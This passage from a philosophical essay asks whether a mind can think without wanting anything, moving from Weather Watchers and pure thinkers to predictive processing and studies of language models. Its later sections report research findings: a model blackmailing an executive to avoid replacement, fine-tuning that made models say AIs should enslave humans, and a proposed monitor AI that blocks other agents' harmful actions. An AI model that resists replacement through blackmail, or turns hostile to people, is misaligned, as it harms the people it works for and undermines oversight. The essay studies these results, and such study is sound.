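Even the patients with auto-activation deficit had wanted things before they fell ill. Philosophers have imagined thinkers who cannot act on their desires, and others who have never wanted anything.

### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* describes the Weather Watchers, a race of intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in a world of objects in space. But their bodies are incapable of any behavior, and no observer could detect any effect of their thoughts. A Watcher might hope all morning for rain and be delighted when it came, with no outward sign of either feeling.

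Strawson argues against the view that to want something is to be disposed to act so as to get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), this is the most widely held theory of desire. Some human cases support him. People want the dead back, for example, though they can do nothing to bring them back. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) describes a man whose friend has argued in a paper that a strange substance on a distant planet is H2O. The man wants his friend to be right, so if he understands the paper, he wants the substance to be H2O, although nothing he does could affect what it is.

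A desire, as defined so far, moves its owner to bring something about, so a Watcher's longing for rain is strictly a hope rather than a desire. The Watcher still has an opposition of value, since it welcomes rain and dreads drought.

*What desire is* (Sinhababu 2005) requires a desire to be linked to both action and feeling. Someone who wants a thing will do what she believes would get it, and will feel pleasure or displeasure as it becomes more or less likely, or when she vividly imagines getting or missing it. A reader of his post invented the Listful, who feel as we do about candy or their children's welfare but never act to bring these things about. Sinhababu thinks the Listful clearly lack desires. The Watchers could pass his test, though, because they never believe that anything they did would bring rain.

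Strawson thinks desire is essentially linked to pleasure, not to action. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, asks why desire should be tied to pleasure any more than to action. If we can imagine beings who want things but can't act, we can presumably also imagine beings who want things but can't feel. His "Disaffected Weather Watchers" still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but they feel nothing either way. In his view, to want rain is to have the attitude we might express by saying "Let it be the case that it rains". Rain meets that standard and drought falls short of it, so these Watchers also have an opposition of value.

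Chalmers removes the standards as well. His extreme Weather Watchers perceive the world and think about it, noticing for example that the rain has stopped, but they have no affect, motivation or action.

### Pure thinkers

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. The definition doesn't mention wants, but in his work on moral status he adds that such a being might also lack affect and any motive to act. He wrote the 2024 paper partly to answer the argument that large language models, AI systems trained on text, can't think because they have no senses. He doesn't claim that these systems are pure thinkers, since they take in and produce text.

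The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina). He imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in space. The man can't see anything or feel the air move, and his limbs don't touch one another. Avicenna thought that the man would affirm his own existence without affirming that he had limbs or that anything existed outside him. As Chalmers points out, the floating man is only roughly a pure thinker, because he has senses but isn't using them. He might also have wants, since nothing in Avicenna's description rules them out.

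Uriah Kriegel's character Zoe is closer in one respect. She is a mathematical genius who once had sensory experiences but no longer does, and she feels no pleasure, pain or emotion.

Chalmers argues that pure thinkers are possible because we can conceive of them, at least at first sight, and he finds nothing that defeats the idea. We can imagine a system that wakes up, judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. A hidden essence of thought could defeat the idea. Scientists might discover that all human thinking depends on a process that requires senses, much as they discovered that water is H2O, but Chalmers sees no good candidate for such a process. The concept of red may depend on the senses, but the evidence suggests that mathematical concepts don't, and even if all human concepts did, other thinkers' concepts might not. He admits these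 arguments are far from conclusive. He also thinks a human born without any working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think.

A pure thinker could think about more than arithmetic. It could think "I think, therefore I am", suppose that something causes its thoughts, and form hypotheses about unnamed quantities that obey certain laws. But it couldn't fully grasp what "red", "loud" or "painful" means, so it would have at best an abstract idea of pain, one of the clearest examples of something bad.

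But a being that proves theorems seems to want at least to think about mathematics, a problem Chalmers raises himself. He suggests an extreme pure thinker that has a brute disposition to think but no desire to, and says it is less clear that this being is possible.

Seli (2017) explains in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* that Strawson also holds that few mental events are actions. On his view, we can prepare to think about a problem, but we don't intentionally control which judgment or idea then comes to us. If he is right, judging needs no more motive than hearing does, though the preparation might still need one.

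What a mind must lack in order to want nothing depends on what wanting is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several theories:

| Theory | Wanting a thing is | A mind that wants nothing has no |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Being disposed to do whatever one believes would bring it about | Tendency to do one thing for the sake of another |
| Pleasure | Being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so, and displeasure when it doesn't | Pleasure or displeasure |
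| Goodness | Believing it good, or its appearing good | Belief or impression that anything is good |
| Attention | Having one's attention keep returning to what counts in its favor | Attention of that kind |
| Learning | Using the thought of it to drive learning from rewards | Learning of that kind |

A philosophical Vulcan wants nothing according to the pleasure theory, but it wants many things according to the goodness theory. On the learning theory, a being could want things even if it could neither move nor feel. A pure thinker would therefore want to finish its proofs if finishing one reinforced the methods that led to it. The Encyclopedia grants that this will probably seem outlandish to anyone who hasn't looked at the neuroscience behind the theory. But the theory shows that we can't assume a mind wants nothing just because it is still and calm.

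### The argument from interpretation

Some philosophers think that having beliefs is a matter of behaving in ways that beliefs would make sense of. Donald Davidson asked how we could come to understand a stranger whose language we had never heard. David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl would determine what he believes and wants. Daniel Dennett held that a thing has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Their views differ in many ways, but they suggest an argument that nothing can think without wanting:

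1. Whatever beliefs best explain a being's behavior are the beliefs it has, and it has no others.
2. Beliefs explain behavior only together with desires.
3. Therefore, a being without desires has no beliefs.

The claim that beliefs explain nothing without desires is familiar from everyday life. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay hears that Sally will be at a party, and we can guess that he will stay away because we think he wants to avoid her. If he wanted to see her, the same belief would lead him to go.

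Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. We infer that she expects rain, but only because we assume that she wants to stay dry. Let p be the probability she gives to rain, and let w be how many times worse she finds getting wet than carrying an umbrella. If she chooses sensibly, she takes the umbrella when p × w is greater than 1. She will take it if she thinks rain 20 percent likely and finds getting wet ten times worse (0.2 × 10 = 2), or if she thinks rain 60 percent likely and finds getting wet twice as bad (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). We can't tell which of these is true just by seeing her take the umbrella. If we know that w is 2, we can infer that p is more than 0.5.

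Now suppose she doesn't mind getting wet or carrying things, and wants nothing else. She is then indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it, whatever she thinks about the weather, so her behavior is consistent with any degree of confidence that it will rain.

If someone wanted nothing, we couldn't work out their beliefs by watching what they did. That would mean they had no beliefs only if behavior settles what a being believes. The Weather Watchers, who believe that it is raining and do nothing, are a counterexample to that assumption if they are conceivable.

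Milligan agrees with Strawson that a Watcher isn't disposed to act just because it would run for shelter if it had legs, as a defender could claim. The conditions that trigger a thing's disposition, on their view, can't include turning that thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, because it would applaud if someone arranged it into an opera lover. Paralyzed people are different because they are already agents, who would act if their bodies let them.

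The defender can also deny that the Watchers have beliefs. This would mean that a creature that sees the sky darken and has the thought that rain is coming has no belief about the weather. That is hard to accept unless one is already convinced that behavior determines whether a creature has beliefs.

A more promising defense counts mental events as behavior. Seeing clouds leads a Watcher to expect rain, and we can explain this by its belief that clouds bring rain, without mentioning any desire. The argument therefore fails on either meaning of "behavior". If it means bodily movement, the Watchers show that behavior doesn't settle belief. If it includes thinking, one belief can explain another without a desire.

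Even bodily behavior might reveal beliefs without desires. Imagine a man who mutters whatever he comes to believe, so that he says "rain" when he sees dark clouds and "bus" when he hears one. If he did this to inform people, he would write notes when he had a sore throat. He doesn't, so his muttering is a tic, like a stutter, and we can learn a good deal about his beliefs from it. Davidson could reply that the man's mutterings mean something only because people have used those words for their own purposes. That may be true, but those purposes needn't be this man's.

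### What else could make a state a belief

A thinker without desires is more plausible on some theories that don't start from behavior. On causal theories, which Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed in different forms, a state is about rain roughly because rain reliably causes it. A Watcher could have such a state without wanting anything.

Simple versions of this theory have trouble explaining mistakes. If smoke on the horizon sometimes produces the same state as rain does, the state could be about "rain or smoke", and then the Watcher is never wrong. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau explain mistakes by the purposes that beliefs serve. Very roughly, a belief is about whatever has to be true for it to serve its purpose, which includes guiding a creature toward what the creature needs or wants. A Watcher's beliefs don't guide it toward anything, so it is unclear what purpose they serve.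 Causal theories are also little help with pure thinkers, because numbers don't cause anything.

Alternatively, a state's place among other mental states might make it a belief. Chalmers favors such a view for abstract concepts. A thinker can grasp "and" by inferring A from "A and B", which doesn't require sight or desire. Owens (2014) treats mental states as dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways. A Watcher can't act, but it could still have the dispositions to think and feel.

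Views that allow a thinker to have beliefs without wants face the difficulty of distinguishing belief from supposition. A detective who supposes that the butler did it draws many of the same conclusions as one who believes it. We can usually tell them apart by what they do, since only the detective who believes it will make an arrest. A pure thinker never acts in this way, but its beliefs and suppositions could differ in other ways. It could take up a supposition at will and drop it at the end of a proof, while a belief would stay until evidence or reasoning removed it. This difference depends on how its thoughts respond to reasons and doesn't require it to want anything.

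### The argument from life

Another group of philosophers thinks that minds have values because living things do. The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem argued in *The Normal and the Pathological* (1943) that life is never indifferent to its conditions, and that even an amoeba prefers some things and excludes others. Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela developed a related idea in *Life after Kant* (2002), as did Evan Thompson in *Mind in Life* (2007). A living thing constantly rebuilds itself from materials around it, and dies if it stops. Its surroundings therefore contain things that help it survive and things that threaten it. On this view, part of an approach called enactivism, making sense of the world means responding to things as helpful or threatening.

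The usual example is a bacterium that swims toward sugar. *E. coli* swims fairly straight for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction. If the sugar concentration around it has risen over the last few seconds, it tends to tumble later, so on the whole it moves toward the source. A chemist can describe the sugar without mentioning food, because the sugar is food only in relation to something that can live on it.

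Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that staying alive isn't enough to explain degrees of better and worse, because a thing that merely keeps itself going is either still going or not. An organism must also be able to detect that it is moving toward the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them. He called this ability adaptivity.

The argument is that a mind needs a point of view from which things mean something, and only a being with something at stake has one. The first thing at stake is its own survival, so every mind sorts the world into what helps it and what threatens it. A mind without any opposition of value would therefore be impossible.

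The bacterium may not sort things in this way. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals that it can't use as food and ignores some that it can. The bacterium responds to molecules that fit its receptors, and it has those receptors because they helped its ancestors survive. Enactivists can reply that the bacterium sometimes makes mistakes about its food, as people do. But we can explain everything it does by its receptors and their history, without supposing that anything means anything to it.

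The main objection is that the argument shows how thought began, not what it requires. Some of the earliest writing in Mesopotamia recorded quantities of grain and livestock, but people later used writing for poetry too. Similarly, brains may have evolved to keep animals alive, but some can now prove theorems that neither help nor threaten anybody.

Enactivists would object that a history book contains a great deal of information, but none of it means anything to the book. They would say that a thinker differs from the book because something is at stake for the thinker. Chalmers's reply to enactivism doesn't address this objection. He argues that arithmetic may require mental action but needn't require bodily movement, whereas the objection is about having something at stake.

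A pure thinker differs from a book even if it cannot die. It is conscious, draws conclusions, notices contradictions and changes its mind. It is hard to see why it would also have to be at risk of death for "two plus two is four" to mean anything to it. Aquinas thought that angels understand a great deal and cannot die. Angels may not exist, but their immortality doesn't seem to make the idea of one contradictory.

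Even if every thinker had to be alive, its thoughts might not contain any opposition of value. A woman's cells take in sugar and repair damage while she works on a geometry problem, and they keep doing so if she stops caring whether she lives. Her body would still have something at stake, so the argument from life could be right about thinkers' bodies without settling what thinkers value.

### Accepting and rejecting

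Reasoning might require a value of its own, even in a mind that doesn't care about survival. Anyone who inquires accepts some claims and rejects others, and this looks like sorting them into good and bad.

True and false seem to be privative opposites by Berker's Neither-Nor Test, since a claim with a definite meaning is normally one or the other. Accepting and rejecting seem to be polar, because we can do neither and suspend judgment. But Gottlob Frege held that to reject the claim that it is raining is to accept that it is not raining. If he was right, there is only one attitude, and the opposition is between the contents of two claims. Franz Brentano disagreed and treated rejecting as no less basic than accepting.

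Even if Brentano was right about this, rejecting a claim isn't the same as disliking it. A doctor may be relieved to reject the claim that a patient has cancer, and sorry to reject the claim that a new drug worked.

Judgment seems to follow evidence whether or not we want it to. If someone offered us $1,000 to believe that the number of stars is even, we could say that we believed it, but we couldn't make ourselves believe it. This counts against René Descartes's view that accepting a claim is an act of will, which would make every judgment depend on something close to wanting. In his *Fourth Meditation* (1641), the understanding only presents ideas, and the will affirms or denies them.

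True and false are still asymmetric, because discovering that a belief is false counts against holding it, while discovering that it is true does not. Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth. David Velleman's *On the Aim of Belief* (2000) allows that this aim may come from a person's own intentions or from mental mechanisms that keep beliefs in line with the evidence. A mind could drop false beliefs without valuing truth, just as the human body keeps its temperature near 37°C by sweating and shivering without anyone having to value that temperature.

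A story that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 suggests that something could reason without even wanting to get the answer right. A tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to accept the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts this too but still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles adds another premise, and so on without end.

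The tortoise lacks a brute disposition to infer. Another belief wouldn't supply it, and neither would a desire for the truth, because he could want the truth, agree that drawing the conclusion would give it to him, and still not draw it. Every reasoner, including every human one, needs this disposition, because at some point a thinker simply has to move from premises to conclusion. That makes Chalmers's extreme pure thinker less strange. Chalmers wasn't sure a mind could rely on such a disposition, but every reasoning mind has to rely on it somewhere.

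True and false are opposites in content, and they also set a standard that beliefs can meet or fail to meet. If any such standard counts as an opposition of value, then every possible thinker has one. But a thinker need not care about meeting the standard. An extreme Weather Watcher that wrongly expected rain would correct its belief when the sun came out, but it would not regret the mistake or wish to avoid another.

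### Brentano's order

Brentano's scheme allows judgment without love or hate, but not the reverse. Dewalque (2018), in *Natural Classes in Brentano's Psychology*, illustrates this order of dependence with raspberry ripple ice cream. I can think of the ice cream without making any judgment about it, but I can't judge that it is my favorite flavor without thinking of it. In the same way, I can't take an interest in anything without judging that something is so.

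Brentano argued for the last of these claims in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He agreed that we can love a thing without believing it exists. But to love it is to love its existing, and whether our love takes the form of joy, sorrow, hope or fear depends on whether we think it exists or is likely to. We also love one thing for the sake of another only if we believe they are connected. He concluded that a being that could love and hate but not judge was inconceivable.

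Roughley reaches a similar result from his own account of wanting. To want it to be the case that it rains, a being must have some idea of what it is for something to be the case, which requires the ability to believe. He says, more cautiously, that believing arguably doesn't depend on wanting.

Both views treat judgment as more basic than love and hate, so a mind's lack of love and hate wouldn't by itself prevent it from judging. But these are claims about single mental acts. A train of thought might depend on some interest even if no single judgment in it does, just as a journey usually requires a destination though a single footstep doesn't. Dewalque notes that in 1874 Brentano himself thought that emotions run through all of human mental life.

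### Choosing what to think about

A thinker also has to attend to one thing instead of another, and this is the most serious problem for a mind without wants. Any claim has endless consequences. From "two is even" it follows that two is even or Paris is in France, that two is even or Paris is in Spain, and so on. A pure thinker that drew conclusions in no particular order would probably never reach anything interesting.

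An intelligence that wants nothing could search for proofs in a fixed order. Suppose its mathematics uses 20 symbols. It could go through every string, starting with the shortest, and check whether each one is a proof. It would check one string before another only because of their order in the list, so it wouldn't favor any of them. In time it would find a proof that there are infinitely many primes. This procedure is coherent but hopelessly slow, because there are 20^100 strings of 100 symbols, or about 10^130, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

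Mathematicians save time by pursuing lines of thought that seem likely to lead to a proof. According to the action theory of desire, someone who takes each step because they believe it will lead to a proof wants the proof. A pure thinker that worked this way would also want something, even if it felt nothing, unless only bodily movements count as action. It would rank some lines of thought above others, and count a dead end against the line that led there.

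So the extreme pure thinker seems conceivable only if it is very bad at mathematics or can think of the right step without looking for it. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a goddess gave him formulas in dreams. He wanted them very much, but we can imagine a mind to which theorems and their proofs occurred, one after another, without its wanting them.

The extreme Weather Watcher can think without wanting anything, because changes in its surroundings can prompt each new thought. It hears thunder because thunder is loud, and judges that a storm is near. When the wind drops, it judges that the storm has passed. It wouldn't discover why storms happen unless the explanation came to it unasked, but it would understand a good deal of what went on around it.

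## Predicting without wanting, in brains and machines

The extreme Weather Watcher hears thunder and expects a storm, but wants nothing. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think the human brain also does nothing except predict. If they are right, either people have no desires or predictions can function as desires.

### Drinking as a prediction

On their theory, predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive from the senses and from inside the body. These predictions needn't be conscious thoughts. When a signal differs from the prediction, the difference is an error, and Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe two ways to remove it. The brain can change the prediction to fit the world, which is how the theory explains perception. Or it can move the body until the world fits the prediction, which is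 how the theory explains action. (Unlike the prediction error in reinforcement learning, this error doesn't show whether things went better or worse than expected.)

Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* quotes a passage in which the philosopher Andy Clark applies the idea to thirst. On his account, a woman's desire for a glass of water is a prediction that she is drinking one now. She isn't, so there is a prediction error until she drinks.

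Most philosophers would instead explain her drinking by a belief and a desire, which they distinguish by what should change when the state and the world don't match. If she finds the glass empty, she should give up any belief that it is full, but if she wants it to be full, she should fill it. In its boldest form, predictive processing posits only one kind of state, which is sometimes revised to fit the world and sometimes leads her to change the world to fit it.

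### The dark room

A dark, silent room is almost perfectly predictable, so a creature that wanted only to predict well should find one and stay there. If a brain's only aim is to avoid prediction errors, it is hard to explain why people go out.

Hunger doesn't obviously solve the problem. Colin Klein points out that a person lying in the dark could accurately predict that her hunger would get worse until she died, without being moved to eat. Curiosity is a better answer, since exploring now may improve one's predictions later, but Sun and Firestone doubt that it explains why people dance, give to charity or ride rollercoasters.

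The best-known reply is in Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, a staged conversation between a physicist (Karl Friston, who developed the mathematics behind the theory), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston argues that surprise depends on what the creature expects as well as on the signals it receives. In information theory, the surprise of an event is

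-log₂ p,

where p is the probability that a model gives to the event. Suppose a woman's model gives a probability of 1/64 to being in a silent dark room at any given moment. If she finds herself in one, the surprise is 6 bits. A cave beetle's model might give the same event a probability of 63/64, so its surprise is only about 0.02 bits. The room is just as monotonous for both of them, but the woman reduces her surprise by leaving and the beetle by staying.

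However, an ordinary expectation would adjust. After a week in the room, the woman would expect darkness when she woke up and would no longer be surprised. Friston's reply therefore needs some expectations that evidence can't easily change, and he says evolution supplies them. A creature whose ancestors survived by keeping warm and fed starts life with a model in which it is warm and fed.

Thornton worries that this makes the theory fit anything. He imagines four robot cameras at a football match that all minimize surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink elephant walks onto the pitch, one camera does nothing, because blobs of color are entirely normal under its model. Another, whose model includes the rules of football, flees. Unless we know a robot's expectations, we can predict almost nothing about what it will do from the fact that it minimizes surprise. Friston answers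 that natural selection would favor one camera over the others. Clark accepts that selection limits the choice, but doubts that the principle alone explains every important feature of a human mind.

Sun and Firestone compare the reply to one by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain all behavior by reward. When Noam Chomsky objected that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they find it rewarding. Saying that a dancer dances because she predicts she won't stay still explains no more than Skinner's answer did.

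This is a serious complaint about predictive processing as an explanation of human behavior. It matters less to the question of whether a mind could run on prediction alone, because a woman with the right fixed expectations would leave the room. But her fixed expectations seem to do everything desires do. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, which defends Friston's reply, gives "an aversion to hypoglycaemia or dehydration" as an example of an inborn expectation, and an aversion is one side of an opposition of value.

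### Desires under another name

Clark accepts much of this. In *Beyond desire?* (2019) he argues that a brain that runs on prediction still has real desires. On his view, desires consist of webs of expectations, some of which can bring about actions, so a single kind of state can be both belief and desire.

Critics doubt that one kind of state can serve as both belief and desire. Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that the proposed solutions to the dark room problem either don't fit the facts or would require impossible amounts of computation. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, describes an example he later used to develop the point. Suppose a man's brain predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If long thirst could weaken this prediction, he might stop expecting to drink instead of looking for a tap, so the prediction must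 resist evidence. But if he learns that the water is contaminated, he should stop drinking it at once, so the prediction must also be open to change. We could add exceptions for contaminated water, religious fasts, hunger strikes and so on, but the list would never end. If his desires are separate from his beliefs, he can stop wanting the water without changing his beliefs about anything else.

Yon and colleagues raise a related problem about reaching for a mug. According to the theory, the brain predicts that the hand is already on the mug, and gives less weight to the signals showing that it isn't. Otherwise the brain would correct the prediction and the hand wouldn't move. But people keep track of their hands as they reach, and adjust if something nudges the hand off course. A single state can't accurately represent the hand as being at the person's side while also representing it as holding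 the mug.

They also mention people with drug addictions, who may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel a strong urge to take it. This example is less convincing, because a defender can say the person makes two predictions, "I will take it" and "I won't enjoy it". The reaching hand is harder to explain this way, since both states concern where the hand is now.

Junker and colleagues think that newer versions of the theory avoid these problems by quietly bringing desires back. In these versions, an agent compares possible plans by a quantity called expected free energy, and tends to choose plans for which it is low:

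expected free energy = risk + expected ambiguity.

Roughly, risk measures how far a plan's likely results are from the outcomes the agent prefers, and ambiguity measures how uncertain the plan would leave the agent. The agent stores its preferred outcomes separately from its picture of the world. Suppose it prefers seeing red to seeing blue, explores its surroundings, and finds only blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Friston calls the preferred outcomes "prior beliefs", but in this mathematics a belief is just a set of probabilities, whatever they are used for. A state that guides choice and persists after the agent discovers that the world doesn't match it is effectively a desire.

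Junker and colleagues say that an agent with no preferred outcomes would choose whichever plan reduced its uncertainty most. By the action theory of desire, this preference for informative plans means that it would want to learn. If it couldn't choose plans and only updated its picture of the world, even that preference would be gone. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* calls the result of leaving out preferences an "epistemic fit", in which the agent's model simply comes to match its surroundings.

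That is roughly the condition of the extreme Weather Watcher, and nothing in the mathematics suggests a contradiction, but no animal is in that condition. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, argue that a living body gives special weight to predictions about itself, such as that its core temperature will stay between 36.5°C and 37.5°C. They define valence as sensitivity to what is good or bad for keeping oneself going, and extend the idea to habits and skills, such as drinking coffee in the morning, which people miss when they skip it. This account is close to the argument from life, and it places the opposition of value inside the predictions.

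### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

An artificial mind need not inherit an animal's fixed expectations. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal", so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake.

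Bostrom says "more or less" because he allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. It could be extremely good at this without caring about kindness or cruelty.

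Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports the idea of minds with values very unlike ours, but not the idea of a mind without values, because it covers only minds that have goals. He mentions systems so alien that nothing in them corresponds to human beliefs and desires, but he still supposes that they would pursue some goal.

The sand counter would even acquire some familiar oppositions. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would often have reason to seek the same means, such as staying in existence. Destruction would count against a plan because it would leave the sand uncounted, even if the sand counter didn't fear destruction or mind it for its own sake.

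Prediction, one of the skills Bostrom lists in his definition of intelligence, doesn't need a goal, because a mind can predict tomorrow's weather without having any use for the answer. But his definition, like Legg and Hutter's, ties intelligence partly to goals, which makes a mind without goals look odder than it has to.

### A scientist that only answers questions

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build a machine of roughly this kind. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), they argue that artificial agents with goals of their own could deceive people or escape human control. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it.

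The system would have two main parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and a second part would use those theories to estimate the probability of each answer to a question. If someone asked whether a compound kills the malaria parasite, the system might answer that there is a 70 percent chance, and explain why. Bengio and colleagues would train it to estimate the probability that an answer is true given the evidence, which has one correct value. They argue that more computing power would therefore make it more accurate, whereas more training can make present systems more prone to deception.

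A prediction can still change what it predicts. If the system announced that a candidate was likely to lose an election, some of her supporters might stay at home. A system that learned to make its forecasts come true in this way would resemble Clark's thirsty woman, whose prediction that she is drinking leads her to drink. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or its answers have no effect. They would also keep its training target independent of the effects of its answers. The design is meant to keep only the predictions that are revised to fit the world, and to remove the kind that can act as desires.

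One proposed use of the Scientist AI is to check the actions of other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an action would cause harm, and a rule would block the action if the probability was too high. If people set the limit at 1 percent and the estimate is 2 percent, the rule blocks the action. The part that predicts needs to understand what people count as harm, but it doesn't need to be against harm.

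Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can design experiments from its predictions alone, in reply to the objection that useful inquiry requires choices about what to investigate. Suppose two theories about a drug are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which is true. The first gives a 90 percent chance that treated cells will swell, and the second gives 10 percent. Checking for swelling would remove about 0.53 bits of the uncertainty on average. Checking for a color change would remove none if both theories give it a 50 percent chance. The system can report these numbers without preferring either experiment.

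This answers part of the objection. The numbers can be used to work out how to investigate the drug, but they give no reason to investigate it rather than the sand on Boracay, since on this measure a bit of information about sand is worth as much as a bit about malaria. People would have to choose the questions. The Scientist AI would then be like the professor with auto-activation deficit, who gave sensible answers once his doctor asked him a question.

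The comparison also shows that the difficulty lies in coming up with hypotheses. The professor did badly on the card-sorting test, where he had to think of possible rules, and a Scientist AI would have to think of possible theories. Perhaps a well-trained network could produce promising ones directly, the way theorems occurred to Ramanujan. The laborious search would then have happened during training, directed by people who wanted results. If the system had to search for theories itself, it would have the pure thinker's problem of choosing what to think about without wanting anything.

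Bengio and colleagues treat hidden agency as a risk that could emerge even when goals are left out of the design, and they propose several safeguards against it. Their paper is a research plan without equations, so it gives better evidence that such an intelligence is conceivable than that anyone can build one. Still, their description withstands scrutiny better than most in this subject, because it explains what prompts the system to think and what the system does with the result.

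### What language models represent

Large language models are a more familiar kind of predictor. Engineers train them to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing, then train them further to behave as helpful assistants. People write constantly about what is good and bad, so a model could hardly predict their writing well without learning the distinction.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a simple network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favorable. One of the network's 4,096 units came to track whether a review was positive or negative. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews, respectively.

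Recent models represent much finer distinctions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and looked for patterns of internal activity that went with each one. The patterns also appeared in new situations where the emotion would make sense, and similar emotions had similar patterns. The main difference among the patterns was roughly between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, much as it is when people rate emotion words.

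A system can represent an opposition in this way just by keeping track of it. A historian can tell which medieval acts counted as honorable without caring about honor. We need different evidence to show that an opposition affects what a model does.

In one test in the Anthropic study, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the man responsible is having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. It did so more often when the researchers artificially strengthened its pattern for desperation, and less often when they strengthened its pattern for calm. The desperation pattern therefore influences the model's own behavior as well as labeling desperation in other people.

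In *Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could be steered from the outside. They asked models to play a game for points, but told them that the highest-scoring option came with pain of a stated intensity. In at least one version, models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly went for points when the pain was mild and gave up points once it was severe enough. The word "pain" in the instructions was enough to produce this change, so no pain need have occurred.

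### Consistent preferences

A model might give way to pain in one game and ignore it in the next. To find out whether models have stable preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked them to choose between pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a life. They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome x an average utility m(x) and a variability s(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

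Φ([m(x) - m(y)] / √[s(x)² + s(y)²]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is ahead by 1 and both variabilities are 1, for example, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

This description fit larger and more capable models better. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model choosing at random would have cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1 percent. They also tended to value a gamble at roughly the average of its possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires.

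Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries far more than lives in others, although a model asked directly would normally answer that all lives count equally.

The models had to pick one of two options, so a model could always pick whichever came first without preferring it. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, which makes such a habit look like indifference, but a weaker habit could still distort the results. The choices a model states may also differ from what it does when it carries out a task. Even so, random answers wouldn't produce so few cycles, so the study is good evidence that large models rank outcomes fairly consistently. Like the traveller's choices, the ranking has no zero point, so it doesn't show that a model treats any outcome as good or bad.

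### Training on bad code

Another experiment suggests that models organize good and bad conduct as a broad contrast. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples didn't mention ethics. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave malicious or otherwise harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, including that artificial intelligences should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions.

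In a comparison, the assistant wrote the same kind of flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. That training didn't have the broad effect, so the flawed code alone wasn't responsible. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant in the first set of examples doing something harmful without the user's knowledge.

The results suggest that something connects sabotage in code with contempt for humanity. If a model had learned good conduct as a list of unrelated rules, training it to break one should have left the others in place. The connection could be a general idea of bad conduct or an idea of a certain kind of character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for the second in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In models with this problem, they identified an internal pattern that was also active when the models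 read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a model's answers worse, and further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behavior.

Either way, the training didn't remove the opposition between good and bad. The retrained model's answers were sometimes on the villain's side, and a story's villain depends on that opposition as much as its hero does.

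### Whether a model feels the difference

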